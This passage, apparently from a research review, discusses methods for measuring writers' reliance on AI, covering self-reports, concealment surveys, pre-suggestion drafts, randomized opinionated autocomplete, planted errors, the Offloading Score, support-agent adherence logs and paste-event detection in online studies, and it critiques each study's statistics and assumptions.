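Memory is a separate problem, which *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) measured directly. The study gave 184 people eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. Each problem called for five ideas, noted in a few keywords, and then a sentence about each idea. Participants wrote half the ideas and half the sentences themselves, and a chatbot supplied the rest, in all four combinations. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence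 they recognised, they said whether the idea and the sentence were their own or made with AI.

The researchers knew the right answers because the program restricted what people could do. People could only paste the chatbot's text and delete parts of it when the chatbot was on, and they could not paste at all when it was off.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
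|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model. Across all items, people were right about 65.8% of ideas and 72.8% of sentences. The 72.8% is lower than every entry in the last column, probably because it includes texts that people failed to recognise as mistakes.

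Guessing would give 50%, so 37.7% means that people usually claimed the AI's idea as their own when they had written the sentence themselves. Self-reports collected a week later would therefore be least reliable for AI ideas in the writer's own words. Researchers most need self-reports for these cases, because copy logs miss them and raters find them hardest to label.

Participants' confidence doesn't help to separate correct answers from wrong ones. For these ideas, they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, and were if anything slightly more confident when they were wrong. Many participants (58.2%) also said they had relied on tone, grammar, length or other features of the writing. They were partly inferring the source from the text, as a rater does, which may be why they did better on sentences than on ideas.

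People made mistakes in both directions. When the chatbot had put their own ideas into sentences, they credited it with about a third of those ideas. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that people who had forgotten the source guessed "AI" for 43% of ideas and 60% of sentences, so a delayed survey may undercount borrowed ideas and overcount borrowed wording. Participants had little reason to lie, since the researchers had told them when to use the chatbot.

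Forty short ideas in one session are probably easier to mix up than the parts of a single essay. But real writers blend AI text with their own much more freely than this program allowed. Asking people immediately after they finish should reduce forgetting, though the experiment didn't test that.

People seem to be even less reliable about their habits in general. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described how they used chatbots before donating their chat histories, and only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. They tended to underreport "oracle" uses, in which they asked for answers to subjective personal questions. When such a use was among a person's three most common, the person had ranked it near the bottom or not mentioned it 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. Software sorted the histories, so some mismatches may be its mistakes. The rest could be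 due to forgetting or embarrassment, and the comparison can't separate them.

### Predictions are not memories

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of evidence to reach a similar-sounding conclusion, that people use AI more than they think. One group of participants looked at simple tasks and said whether they would prefer to do each one alone or with AI. Another group did the tasks with an optional chatbot. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, and the second used it for 47%. On the easier versions, such as naming one Olympic medallist, the figures were 20% and 38%.

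No participant both gave an estimate and did the tasks, so the experiment can't show that anyone misjudged or misremembered their own behaviour. The researchers kept the groups separate because stating a preference might have influenced what people did next. The question also asked what people would *prefer*, and someone who would rather add 27 and 56 alone may still type the sum into a chatbot that is already on the screen. The experiment counted anyone who sent the chatbot a prompt as a user, even if they ignored the reply.

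The results are still a good reason not to ask people in advance how much they will use AI. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, people who had to do the first two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, while those who had to do the first two alone chose it for 27.7%. Someone answering a questionnaire at the start of a session can hardly foresee this effect. People also expected AI to save about 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8, so their beliefs about why they use it may be no more accurate than their estimates of how often they do.

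### Why writers conceal AI use

Some writers remember using AI but don't disclose it. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students. Most hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming the screen. Eight of the 19 were comfortable telling certain people, such as close friends or others who used AI openly. A student's answer may therefore depend on whether a friend, a stranger or a teacher is asking.

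Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tried to estimate how much people conceal by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers' use. They reasoned that people are franker about others, and that the two answers should agree on average because every student is also somebody's peer. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, about 60% of students said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did.

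If 90% is right, a third of the students who use AI denied it. But students may overestimate their peers' use, perhaps because people mention using AI and don't mention it when they haven't. If the true figure were 75%, only one user in five would have denied it. The researchers also showed undergraduates the results and asked for explanations, and many mentioned shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. Kale told The Hechinger Report that students also worry about looking dishonest. These explanations make concealment plausible, but the students had just been told about the gap and were giving opinions about other people, not admitting that they had lied in the first survey.

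*Generative AI in Higher Education*, a 2025 survey at a liberal arts college, found almost no gap between students' estimates of their peers' AI use and their own reported use. Students estimated that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% reported using AI themselves. However, the second figure includes students who used AI only occasionally or for other purposes. If students had been asked whether they regularly used AI for schoolwork, fewer would probably have said yes, and the gap would have been wider. It's hard to say whether it would have come anywhere near 30 points.

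Embarrassment may lead people to overreport their AI use as well as underreport it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggests that employees might exaggerate their AI use if their employer wants them to use it, and Imas agrees that context matters. A researcher therefore can't correct self-reports by adding a fixed percentage to every figure.

Asking writers how they use AI is more informative than asking how much they use it, but both rely on honest answers. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, points out that a question about frequency can't distinguish a student who checks citations with AI from one who builds a whole paper on its output. He sorted 382 undergraduates into four types from their questionnaire answers. Only 4.5% were classified as "Dependent", while 34.3% were "Strategic",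 the most thoughtful type. Perhaps few students are dependent on AI, but students also have the most reason to hide dependence because it is the least flattering kind of use.

Survey researchers use methods such as anonymity and indirect questions to make it easier to answer honestly. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of these methods, warns that they can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. A long promise of secrecy, for instance, may suggest to a student that there is something to hide. Questions about peers have a further drawback for writing studies, because they estimate how common AI use is in a group rather than whether a particular text involved it.

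As soon as writers finish a particular text, researchers can show them the suggestion and their final version, and ask them to mark what they took from the suggestion and what they had already thought of. The writers then don't have to remember much or decide what "use" means. Researchers can also promise that the answers won't affect pay or grades. The log can partly check the answers, since a writer who pasted a paragraph and marks it as their own has either forgotten or concealed the pasting. But it can't check a claim like "I'd already thought of that" unless it includes a draft from before the suggestion appeared.

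## Comparing with what the writer would have written without the AI

Writers who say they had already thought of an idea are making a claim about what they would have written without the AI. To test this claim, researchers need a substitute for the text the writer never wrote.

A writer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion might have typed the same phrase anyway, and a suggestion can also change a text when the writer copies none of its words. Suppose a resident in the invented library consultation plans to support Sunday opening, then reads the AI's idea of closing on Monday mornings to pay for it. The resident starts to worry about what else the library might cut, and writes that the opening hours should stay as they are. The letter contains none of the AI's words or ideas, but without the AI it would have supported Sunday opening.

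### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Reliance is a difference between two outcomes: the text someone writes with the AI, and the text the same person would have written on the same occasion without it. Only one of them ever exists. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, treat decisions in the same way: the AI caused a decision if the decision would have been different without it. They illustrate this with made-up figures for doctors who look for cancer in medical images. Adding up those figures gives this table:

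| | Alone: cancer | Alone: no cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI: cancer | 22.5% | 9.5% | 32% |
| With AI: no cancer | 10% | 58% | 68% |
| Total | 32.5% | 67.5% | 100% |

The AI changes 19.5% of the diagnoses, but the share of cancer diagnoses falls only from 32.5% to 32%. Researchers who compare doctors with and without the AI see only the totals, not the four cells that make them up, so they could easily conclude that the AI made almost no difference. If they knew which patients had cancer, they would see that it improved accuracy, but essays rarely have a right answer of this kind.

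Asking people what they would have done alone is not a good way to find out. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overestimate their accuracy without AI and, after an AI error, to believe wrongly that they would have avoided it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. This is easier to observe than what the person would have done without the AI, but it has the same weaknesses as counting how often people agree with an AI.

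### A draft from before the suggestion

The most direct stand-in for the missing text is a draft that the writer finished before seeing the suggestion, like User 220's first answer. Research on numerical advice has long used first answers in this way to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, people estimated distances between cities. Someone who guesses 400 km for the flight from Paris to Amsterdam, receives the advice "500 km" and settles on 430 km has moved 30 of the 100 km towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.3. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that the average is usually about that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 17,296 people and found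 that they moved 32% of the way towards advisers who seemed poor and 48% towards those who seemed good. However, a mean of 0.3 could come either from everyone moving 30% of the way or from three people in ten adopting the advice completely while the rest ignored it.

The formula doesn't always work well, even for numbers. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions* had to exclude 2.33% of its answers for this reason. Some people also overshoot the advice, which gives a weight above 1.

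Prose doesn't fit the formula because a draft and a suggestion are not two points on one scale. The final text may differ from both, or it may contain both in full, like the hotel answer that recommended both credit cards. The formula can handle subjective opinions if people give them as numbers. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* applies it to opinions about how trustworthy a face looks, which people gave on a scale from 0 to 100.

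A rough substitute is the rise in similarity to the suggestion between the draft and the final text. Suppose a draft scores 0.10 and the final version 0.25. Some of that 0.15 rise may come from ordinary revision that happens to match the suggestion. If a second group revises without a suggestion and its scores rise by 0.04, the suggestion accounts for about 0.11. Without such a group, the researcher has to assume that the writer had finished thinking when they submitted the draft.

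Writing a draft first can also change what the writer does next. In *Borrowed or kept?*, one group had to submit their own thesis and outline before using the AI, and then compare its points with theirs. Another group had the AI generate the argument and used its output with minimal change. The researchers tested whether these two ways of working affected people's later reasoning. Asking participants for a draft, even if only to measure their reliance on the AI, may therefore reduce that reliance. Researchers could check this by requiring drafts from a randomly chosen half of the participants and comparing the final texts of the two halves.

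### Random assignment to different suggestions

Other people's texts can also stand in for what the writer would have written without the AI. If a study randomly assigns who sees which suggestions, the groups should be alike on average in every other way, so any systematic difference between their texts comes from the suggestions.

In a well-known early example, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Of these, 507 wrote alone, 508 had an assistant built on GPT-3 that argued in favour of social media, and 491 had one that argued against it. The assistant made suggestions when people paused, and they could press Tab to accept a word. Another 500 people then labelled the opinion in each sentence.

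People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good. The ratio comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio, which would mean a rise from 28% to about 44% of sentences. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

Using two assistants that suggest opposing views makes the result easier to interpret. Any assistant interrupts people and may change how much they write, but both groups had one, so the difference between them must come from the views in the suggestions.

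The logs alone would have made the assistants seem less influential. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and about a quarter of people never accepted one. Most also denied any influence. Among people who shared the assistant's view, 34% agreed that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of the others. We can't tell from the experiment which of the people who didn't agree were mistaken, because it measures only average differences between groups.

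Jakesch and colleagues also found a larger effect among people who wrote quickly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistants shifted the opinion in the text by 0.38 for those who took less than 160 seconds and by 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. They conclude that convenience explains only part of the effect. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because writing time wasn't randomly assigned and accepting suggestions itself saves time.

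*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, the researchers deliberately didn't ask for opinions before the task, since people who have stated a position may feel committed to it. They asked afterwards what people had thought beforehand, but the assistants had influenced those answers too. The follow-up experiment avoided both problems by measuring opinions weeks before the task. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its view, and the control group did not.

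In the other experiment, opinions on standardised testing moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no words and whose acceptance logs would be empty. Those people weren't a random sample, because they chose not to accept anything. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. If that was also true here, this group would have leaned against the AI's view from the start, which would have hidden some of the shift. The experiment measured opinions in a survey, so it shows influence on the writers but not directly on their texts.

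Randomly assigning writers to an assistant doesn't randomize the suggestions they see, because each suggestion continues what the writer has already typed and can reflect the writer's opinion. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistants suggested supported the intended side, but only 62% did when the writer had begun the sentence. This is a further problem for the link that *Reactive Writers* found between suggested topics and topics in the final text, because a writer who is about to raise a topic may prompt the model to suggest it.

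Researchers can avoid this by writing the suggestions in advance. The University of Chicago's *Who Gets Hired, Paid and Liked?* describes an experiment in which people evaluated two job candidates, Jennifer and John, from memory. Some people received phrases about Jennifer's competence, such as "analytical and logical approach", and others received phrases about her warmth. The suggestions about John were always neutral. People accepted suggestions at high rates whatever the phrases were about, so counting acceptances would hardly distinguish the groups. The evaluations of John help to show how each person writes when the phrases aren't slanted.

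### Planted content

Researchers can also add details to the AI's suggestion that the writer is very unlikely to produce alone, such as the false claims about company policy. If those details appear in the writer's text, that single text is evidence of both use and reliance.

For *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built Clover, a code editor extension that suggests one line at a time. Fifty-five students in a programming course used it for up to an hour on a standard exercise. The researchers made Clover occasionally suggest a line that didn't fit what the student was trying to do, such as one that lowered a counter when the program needed to raise it. A student who accepted the line failed an "attention check". The students didn't know about these checks.

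Clover counted a suggestion as accepted if the student pressed Tab or typed out the whole line. CoAuthor's rule would record a typed-out line as a dismissal. On average, each student accepted 17.1 suggestions with Tab and typed out 1.3. Of the 71 typed-out suggestions, students completed ten with Tab and changed 53 immediately afterwards. With code this short, some of the typed matches may be lines the student would have written anyway. If a student typed out a wrong line that had been planted in the suggestions, that would be much better evidence that they used the suggestion.

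Students who pressed Tab more often also failed more checks, with a correlation of 0.73. This is partly because both figures are acceptance rates, one for all suggestions and the other for the planted wrong ones, so a student who accepts everything scores 100% on both. The difference between a student's acceptance rates for sound and planted suggestions would be more useful. A student who accepts 80% of the sound suggestions and 10% of the planted ones is using the tool heavily but checking it, while one who accepts 80% of both doesn't check it.

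Failed checks correlated only weakly with the quality of the finished program (−0.17). Students could accept a wrong line and fix it later, but Hutchison and colleagues didn't track whether they did. Searching the final programs for the planted lines would show how many survived.

Planted content depends on three assumptions:

- Writers wouldn't have produced it themselves. Students do sometimes lower a counter by mistake, so a control group without the AI should do the same exercise.
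- Writers treat it like any other suggestion. Someone who notices an absurd error may read everything more carefully from then on, which lowers the rate of use for the rest of the session.
- It survives editing. A writer who deletes the false sentence and keeps the rest has still used the AI, so the count is a minimum.

An unusual but accurate detail, such as an obscure example, would be less likely than an error to put people on their guard or harm their work.

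### The Offloading Score

A fourth approach is to have a language model work out what the person would have had to do without the AI. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, use it to estimate how much work people hand over. They record a person's screen, keystrokes and clicks, and a model turns the recording into a list of steps, such as "Send prompt and review AI's plan". Another model, GPT-5.2, picks out the steps that involved AI and replaces each with the steps an average person would have needed to reach the same goal alone. If the observed list has *n* steps and the list without AI has *m*,

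Offloading Score = (m − n) / m.

Suppose someone takes ten steps, two of them with AI, and the model replaces each of those two with six human steps. Then m is 8 + 12 = 20 and the score is 10/20 = 0.5.

This comparison differs from the one in the library example. The simulated person takes more steps to reach the same result, so the score estimates the effort saved, not how the result would have differed. Without the AI, a real person might have left out a feature or written a shorter essay. The score is also based on an average person, although the same task may take an expert two steps and a beginner twenty.

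The examples on the *Offloading Score* website suggest that the model can also overestimate the work saved. In one, a developer asked an AI how to add a recipe search and read its plan. The model replaced this with seven steps, including writing and testing the search function. But the developer implemented and tested the search later in the same workflow, so that work counts both as done by the developer and as saved by the AI.

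#### How people used the output

GPT-5.2 also labels what the person did with each piece of AI output:

- **Directly reuse:** took it with little or no change.
- **Adapt and apply:** took an idea or structure and changed it substantially.
- **Question, debug or push back:** challenged it or asked for a correction.
- **Reject:** showed no clear sign of using it.

The instructions tell the model to rely on visible actions and not to infer hidden learning. This makes the labels easier to check, but "reject" then covers both a person who refused a suggestion and one who took an idea from it without visibly acting on it.

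To test the labels, two programmers independently labelled each of 100 steps. They agreed on 84%, and the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.854. For a second set of labels, on whether people had used the AI for planning, execution, feedback or coordination, agreement was 78% and the reported kappa 0.803. These can't be ordinary kappas. Rearranging the usual formula gives

agreement − kappa = chance agreement × (1 − agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

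and the right-hand side can't be negative, so kappa can never exceed raw agreement. If both programmers had used the four labels equally often, the kappas would be about 0.79 and 0.71. The reported values would require chance agreement to be below zero.

The paper doesn't explain how they were calculated. They may be weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses and can exceed raw agreement. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* discusses such measures. But weights would make little sense for planning, execution, feedback and coordination, which have no natural order. A simple mistake is also possible. Until the researchers clarify this, the raw percentages are safer to use.

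GPT-5.2 matched the "majority" human label for 81% of the steps on output use and 80% on the second set. Only two people labelled each step, so there was no majority when they disagreed, and the paper doesn't say how those cases were settled.

#### Does the score measure reliance?

Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 participants to each rate five simulated steps from their own sessions. They report that over 85% of the steps were plausible, but this figure counts ratings at the midpoint of the five-point scale. Just over 60% received one of the two favourable ratings. In a second check, simulated workflows resembled human workflows for the same task more than those for other tasks. This shows that the model stayed on topic, but it doesn't show that the model produced the right number of steps, which the score depends on.

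The score was stable when they changed the model or paraphrased some steps, but it fell by 12.9% when they replaced a fifth of the AI steps with human ones, which the formula more or less guarantees.

In the main test, 40 freelance developers built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group.

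| Measure | 1 hour | 4 hours | p-value | Correlation with time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading Score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 | 0.37 |
| Share of final code from AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 | 0.17 |
| Self-reported mental effort | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 | −0.01 |
| Share of steps involving AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 | Not reported |

The score passed the test. People in the one-hour group also directly reused more of the AI's output (25.6% of labelled interactions, compared with 11.9%) and rejected less of it (15.6%, compared with 22.8%).

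Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that the score is more sensitive than simpler measures, but the evidence is weak. With 20 people in each group, a p-value of 0.072 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29, so the 0.17 reported for AI code is probably too low or comes from a different calculation. They also don't test whether the score did significantly better than the other measures.

The last row is a bigger problem, because the share of steps involving AI also separated the groups and needs no simulation. Padmakumar and colleagues report this share as background and leave it out of their comparison. If every AI step stood for six human ones, the shares in that row would give scores of 0.45 and 0.33, very close to the real averages. The simulation therefore seems to have added little to the difference between the groups, although it may matter more for comparing individuals. The researchers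 also describe the score as strongly correlated with measures of how much people used the AI.

The score correlated less strongly with what people reported. People with higher scores felt less ownership of the project (−0.37) and were somewhat more likely to credit the AI with the thinking (0.23). Trust in the AI was almost unrelated to the score (−0.07).

The researchers also asked participants ten questions about how their own program worked. Higher scores were associated with slightly worse answers, a correlation of −0.145, which could easily be chance among 40 people. The correlation strengthened to −0.440 after they excluded a cluster of 11 people with fairly high scores and good answers. They chose the cluster after seeing the results, and removing the people who least fit a downward trend is bound to make the trend steeper.

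Five of those 11 people said they had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build. They may never have been able to take the simulated route to the same result, and a count of saved steps understates the difference the AI made for them.

Nobody has yet validated the score on prose, where much of the effort doesn't appear on the screen. A writer may spend ten minutes deciding what to argue and two minutes typing, and a recording would show only the typing. If an AI suggestion settles what to argue in a few seconds, it has replaced most of the work, but the model can't estimate how much from the recording with any confidence.

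## Copy and paste records in workplaces and online research

A company whose staff answer thousands of customers a day has to rely on what its software records to tell whether they use AI-generated text. It can rarely ask writers for a first draft or plant a false detail in a suggestion, as researchers can in an experiment, and nobody has time to read every message and judge whether the AI shaped it. Researchers who recruit people online have a harder problem, because the AI is usually outside the page they control. They can see that someone pasted text into a form, but they have to work out where it came from.

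### Copied, or typed much the same

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a large software company. The agents, mostly in the Philippines, used chat to answer technical questions from small American businesses. Some had an assistant, built on a GPT model, that followed the conversation and suggested replies only the agent could see. Agents with the assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour.

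The researchers call the share of suggestions that an agent adopted "adherence". The firm that built the assistant counted a suggestion as adopted if the agent copied it or typed "highly similar content" by hand, so the measure combines copy events with a text comparison. Average adherence was 38%, and the middle half of individual agents' monthly figures lay between 23% and 50%. Elsewhere the paper gives the average as 35%, perhaps because the 38% figure gives more weight to agents who received more suggestions.

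The definition sets no threshold for "highly similar", which matters because support chats are full of stock phrases. One of the paper's example suggestions is "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", but an agent could type "Happy to help you fix this" without the suggestion.

Such coincidences are probably most common among the best agents. The assistant's makers marked top performers' conversations in the training data so that the model would learn from them. Because the assistant imitates these agents, a top agent who never looked at its suggestions would still often type something similar.

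Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar adherence among strong and weak agents, although the tool did not make the strongest more productive. They suggest that top agents may be over-relying on it, accepting adequate suggestions to save the effort of writing better replies. But some of the top agents' adherence could be coincidence. The company could check by having the assistant generate suggestions for chats from before anyone had access to it, and counting how many the agents appear to have adopted.

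Adherence also rose over time. Agents with more than a year's experience began at 30% and those with less than three months at 37%, and the two groups converged after about five months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think sceptical agents came to value the suggestions, which is plausible, but the agents were also learning from the assistant. During software outages, when no suggestions appeared, agents who had followed it closely still finished chats faster than they had before getting the tool. Agents who have learned the assistant's phrases will type them from memory, which also counts as adherence. The makers also kept training the model on new conversations, so its suggestions may have become more like what agents were about to type anyway. Separate figures for copied and typed replies would help show how much of the rise came from these two processes.

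Agents with low adherence can still benefit from the assistant. The fifth of agents with the lowest adherence in their first month became 10% more productive, compared with nearly 25% for the highest fifth. Some agents in the lowest fifth followed more suggestions later. The assistant also gave agents links to technical documents, and an agent who read one and explained the solution in their own words would have a low adherence score.

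### Sent with one click

Alibaba used a stricter definition in an experiment on its shopping platform Taobao in early 2024. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that the company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new support agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The agents could send a suggestion unchanged with one click, copy it into the chat box and edit it, or ignore it. A chat counted as a use only if the agent sent or copied a suggestion, so typing a reply did not count even if it closely matched one.

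| | Software company | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion copied or sent unchanged | Counts | Counts |
| Closely matching reply typed by hand | Counts | Does not count |
| What the percentage is a share of | Suggestions | Chats |
| Average | 38% | 28.7% |

Suppose an agent receives four suggestions in one chat, sends the first with a click, types a close match to the second and ignores the other two. The software company's measure gives 2/4, or 50%. Alibaba's measure records a use for the whole chat. If the agent had typed both replies, the software company's measure would still give 50%, but Alibaba's would record no use. The two averages in the table therefore can't show which company's agents relied more on AI.

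When Alibaba's records do show that an agent used a suggestion, they are unusually good evidence, much stronger than a click on an ordinary copy button. Agents sent suggestions unchanged in 21.9% of their chats and edited them in 7.0%, so customers received the AI's exact words in about three-quarters of the recorded uses.

The average is 28.7% if each agent's day counts equally and 21.5% if each chat does. Agents used the assistant less when they were handling several chats at once, and counting each chat equally gives more weight to busy agents. Use also varied widely between agents, with 17.9% of those with access never using a suggestion and 6.2% using one in every chat.

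When Ni and colleagues sorted the agents by their earlier customer ratings, recorded use fell from 39.3% of chats in the lowest-rated fifth to 18.3% in the highest. There was no such decline with skill at the software company. Its measure counts it as use when strong agents type what the assistant would have suggested, while Alibaba's does not, so the definitions could explain part of the difference. The work was also different, and all of Alibaba's agents had been in the job for less than a year.

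Ni and colleagues estimate that going from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them would add 2.14 points to the lowest-rated agents' average rating on a five-point scale. These agents started at about 2.18, so they would end up at about 4.3, well above the 4.0 at which the highest-rated agents started. That seems like a large gain from a suggested diagnosis and a next step. The log may have missed some use of the assistant, because agents could have read the suggestions and typed the same thing themselves. In that case, the benefit was spread over more chats than the log shows. Alternatively, something other than the assistant may have raised their ratings.

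Ni and colleagues have some evidence against unrecorded use. They looked separately at agents who had the assistant but never clicked on a suggestion, and found no significant effect on the main outcomes, so having suggestions on the screen apparently did little for these agents. But an agent who clicks on no suggestions for four weeks has probably stopped reading them, so this result is weaker evidence about agents who clicked in some chats and typed in others.

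Some software for answering patients' messages shows the doctor an AI draft before they start writing. The doctor can press a button such as "Start with draft" to put the draft in the reply box, or begin with an empty box. Pressing the button is an acceptance event, and it shows only how the reply began. The record is the same whether the doctor sends the draft untouched or keeps the greeting and rewrites everything else. If the doctor reads the draft, chooses the empty box and gives the same advice, there is no record of use.

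Suppose a clinic's doctors press the button for 20 of every 100 drafts, and on average a quarter of each of those drafts reaches the patient. The clinic could truthfully report that its doctors start with 20% of the drafts, but if the drafts are about equally long, patients receive only 5% of the text the AI wrote. To find the second figure, the clinic has to save every draft and compare it with the message sent.

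### Where the pasted text came from

Companies at least know what their own AI assistant suggested. Researchers who pay people online to write usually don't know whether those people used AI, and many have looked for signs of it in paste events.

An early attempt shows how misleading the raw count can be. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, summarise abstracts of medical papers. They logged pasting by keyboard and by menu, and found it in 41 of 46 summaries (89%). They also trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries by ChatGPT. The classifier did not use the paste log. At a strict setting, it gave these results:

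| | Worker pasted text | Worker pasted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as AI-written | 15 | 0 |
| Classified as human-written | 26 | 5 |

Every summary classified as AI-written involved pasting, but so did most of the others. Counting every summary that involved pasting as AI-written would have put the rate at 89% instead of 33%. That is still nearly twice the 46% given by the classifier's looser setting.

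Much of the innocent pasting came from the task itself, as workers copied difficult phrases, or the entire abstract, into the text box and rearranged them. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore measured the longest passage that each summary shared with its abstract. In 13 of the pasted summaries, this passage was less than a tenth of the abstract's length. The classifier labelled ten of those 13 as AI-written, so the source of the pasted text was much more informative than the pasting itself.

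The researchers also used the paste log to check the classifier. They assumed that the five workers who pasted nothing had written their own summaries, and the classifier labelled all five summaries as human-written. This supports the classifier's accuracy only if none of the five workers had retyped text from ChatGPT, and five summaries are too few to show much about how often it mislabels human writing as AI-generated.

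The follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task a few weeks later with 161 people on Prolific, a platform made for research. Only 53% of them (about 85 people) pasted anything. The classifier labelled 55% of their summaries as AI-written (about 47), compared with 9% of the rest (about 7 of 76). If the classifier was right every time, paste events detected 87% of the AI-written summaries and wrongly flagged about 36% of the human-written ones.

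The classifier presumably made some mistakes. The seven AI-labelled summaries without pasting could be retyped ChatGPT text or human writing that was mislabelled, and the log doesn't show which. As on Mechanical Turk, some workers pasted from the abstract. Five of the summaries classified as human shared more than half their text with the abstract, while none of the AI-labelled ones shared more than 40%.

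### Rules for a suspicious paste

A researcher can reduce the false alarms by looking for a pattern of copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried this in a survey on drones and privacy, which 250 people took on Prolific or Mechanical Turk in mid-2025. Among the 199 people who were able to paste, 30.7% copied or pasted at least once. Xu and Malkin flagged only those who met one of three conditions:

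- The person copied at least ten words from the survey and also pasted at least ten words from outside it.
- The person pasted at least once for every open-ended question.
- The pasted text contained words from a chatbot's own page. One participant pasted "Ask ChatGPT", the label on a pop-up button, and removed it before submitting.

The first rule flags people who copy a question into a chatbot and paste back an answer. It does not flag people who copy their own answer into a grammar checker or quote the survey in their reply. The second rule covers people who give the chatbot a screenshot instead of copying text.

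Xu and Malkin combined these rules with a question at the end of the survey asking whether the person had used AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of the people on Prolific (four out of 50) and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk. Because the Prolific sample was so small, the true rate there could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of the participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests some of the 49 responses came from people working together or from the same person.

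Nobody knows how accurate the rules are, because Xu and Malkin developed them by inspecting the same responses that they then flagged, and had no responses whose origin they knew for certain. They compared the rules with the opinions of two raters, who judged how likely it was that an AI had written each person's answers. The rules flagged 80% of the people whom the raters suspected, but not the other six. They also flagged 11 people whom the raters accepted.

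These numbers imply that the raters suspected 30 people, of whom the rules flagged 24. The raters' suspicion rate was 17.9%, so the comparison seems to cover about 168 people rather than 199. On that reading, the raters and the rules agreed on 151 people and kappa is about 0.68, slightly higher than the kappa between the copy log and the raters in Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment. But the raters here judged the answers by their style, with no AI suggestion to compare them with. Neither the raters nor the paste rules would detect a plain AI answer that someone had retyped.

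The survey's question about AI use was of little help on Prolific, where nobody reported using it, including the five people flagged across the three versions run there. On Mechanical Turk, 19 people said they had used AI, and the paste rules had already flagged 17 of them. A "yes" answer does not always mean that someone used AI, since people who click answers at random will sometimes choose it.

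The rules can still flag innocent people. Someone who writes every answer in a word processor, for fear of losing it, pastes once per question. Xu and Malkin think this is uncommon and suggest asking participants not to do it. A person who isn't fluent in English might copy a question into a translation program, write an answer in their own language and paste in the translation. This is the same round trip that the first rule flags, even though the opinion is the person's own. Xu and Malkin count AI help with grammar and wording as AI use because they can't distinguish a polished answer from one that the AI invented. A researcher who objects only to invented answers will flag too many people with these rules.

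The evidence doesn't justify their confidence that people rarely retype AI text. They argue that retyping an answer would save no time compared with writing one, so it's "unclear why someone would do that". But a participant who has no opinion about drones may want one that takes only 20 seconds to type. User 220, the poetry readers and the essay writers all had ways of using AI text that left no copy event, even in experiments where they had little to hide.

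### When researchers block pasting

If people usually paste in AI-generated text, a simple remedy is to disable pasting on the page. It is hard to tell whether this works, though, because it also removes some of the evidence of AI use.

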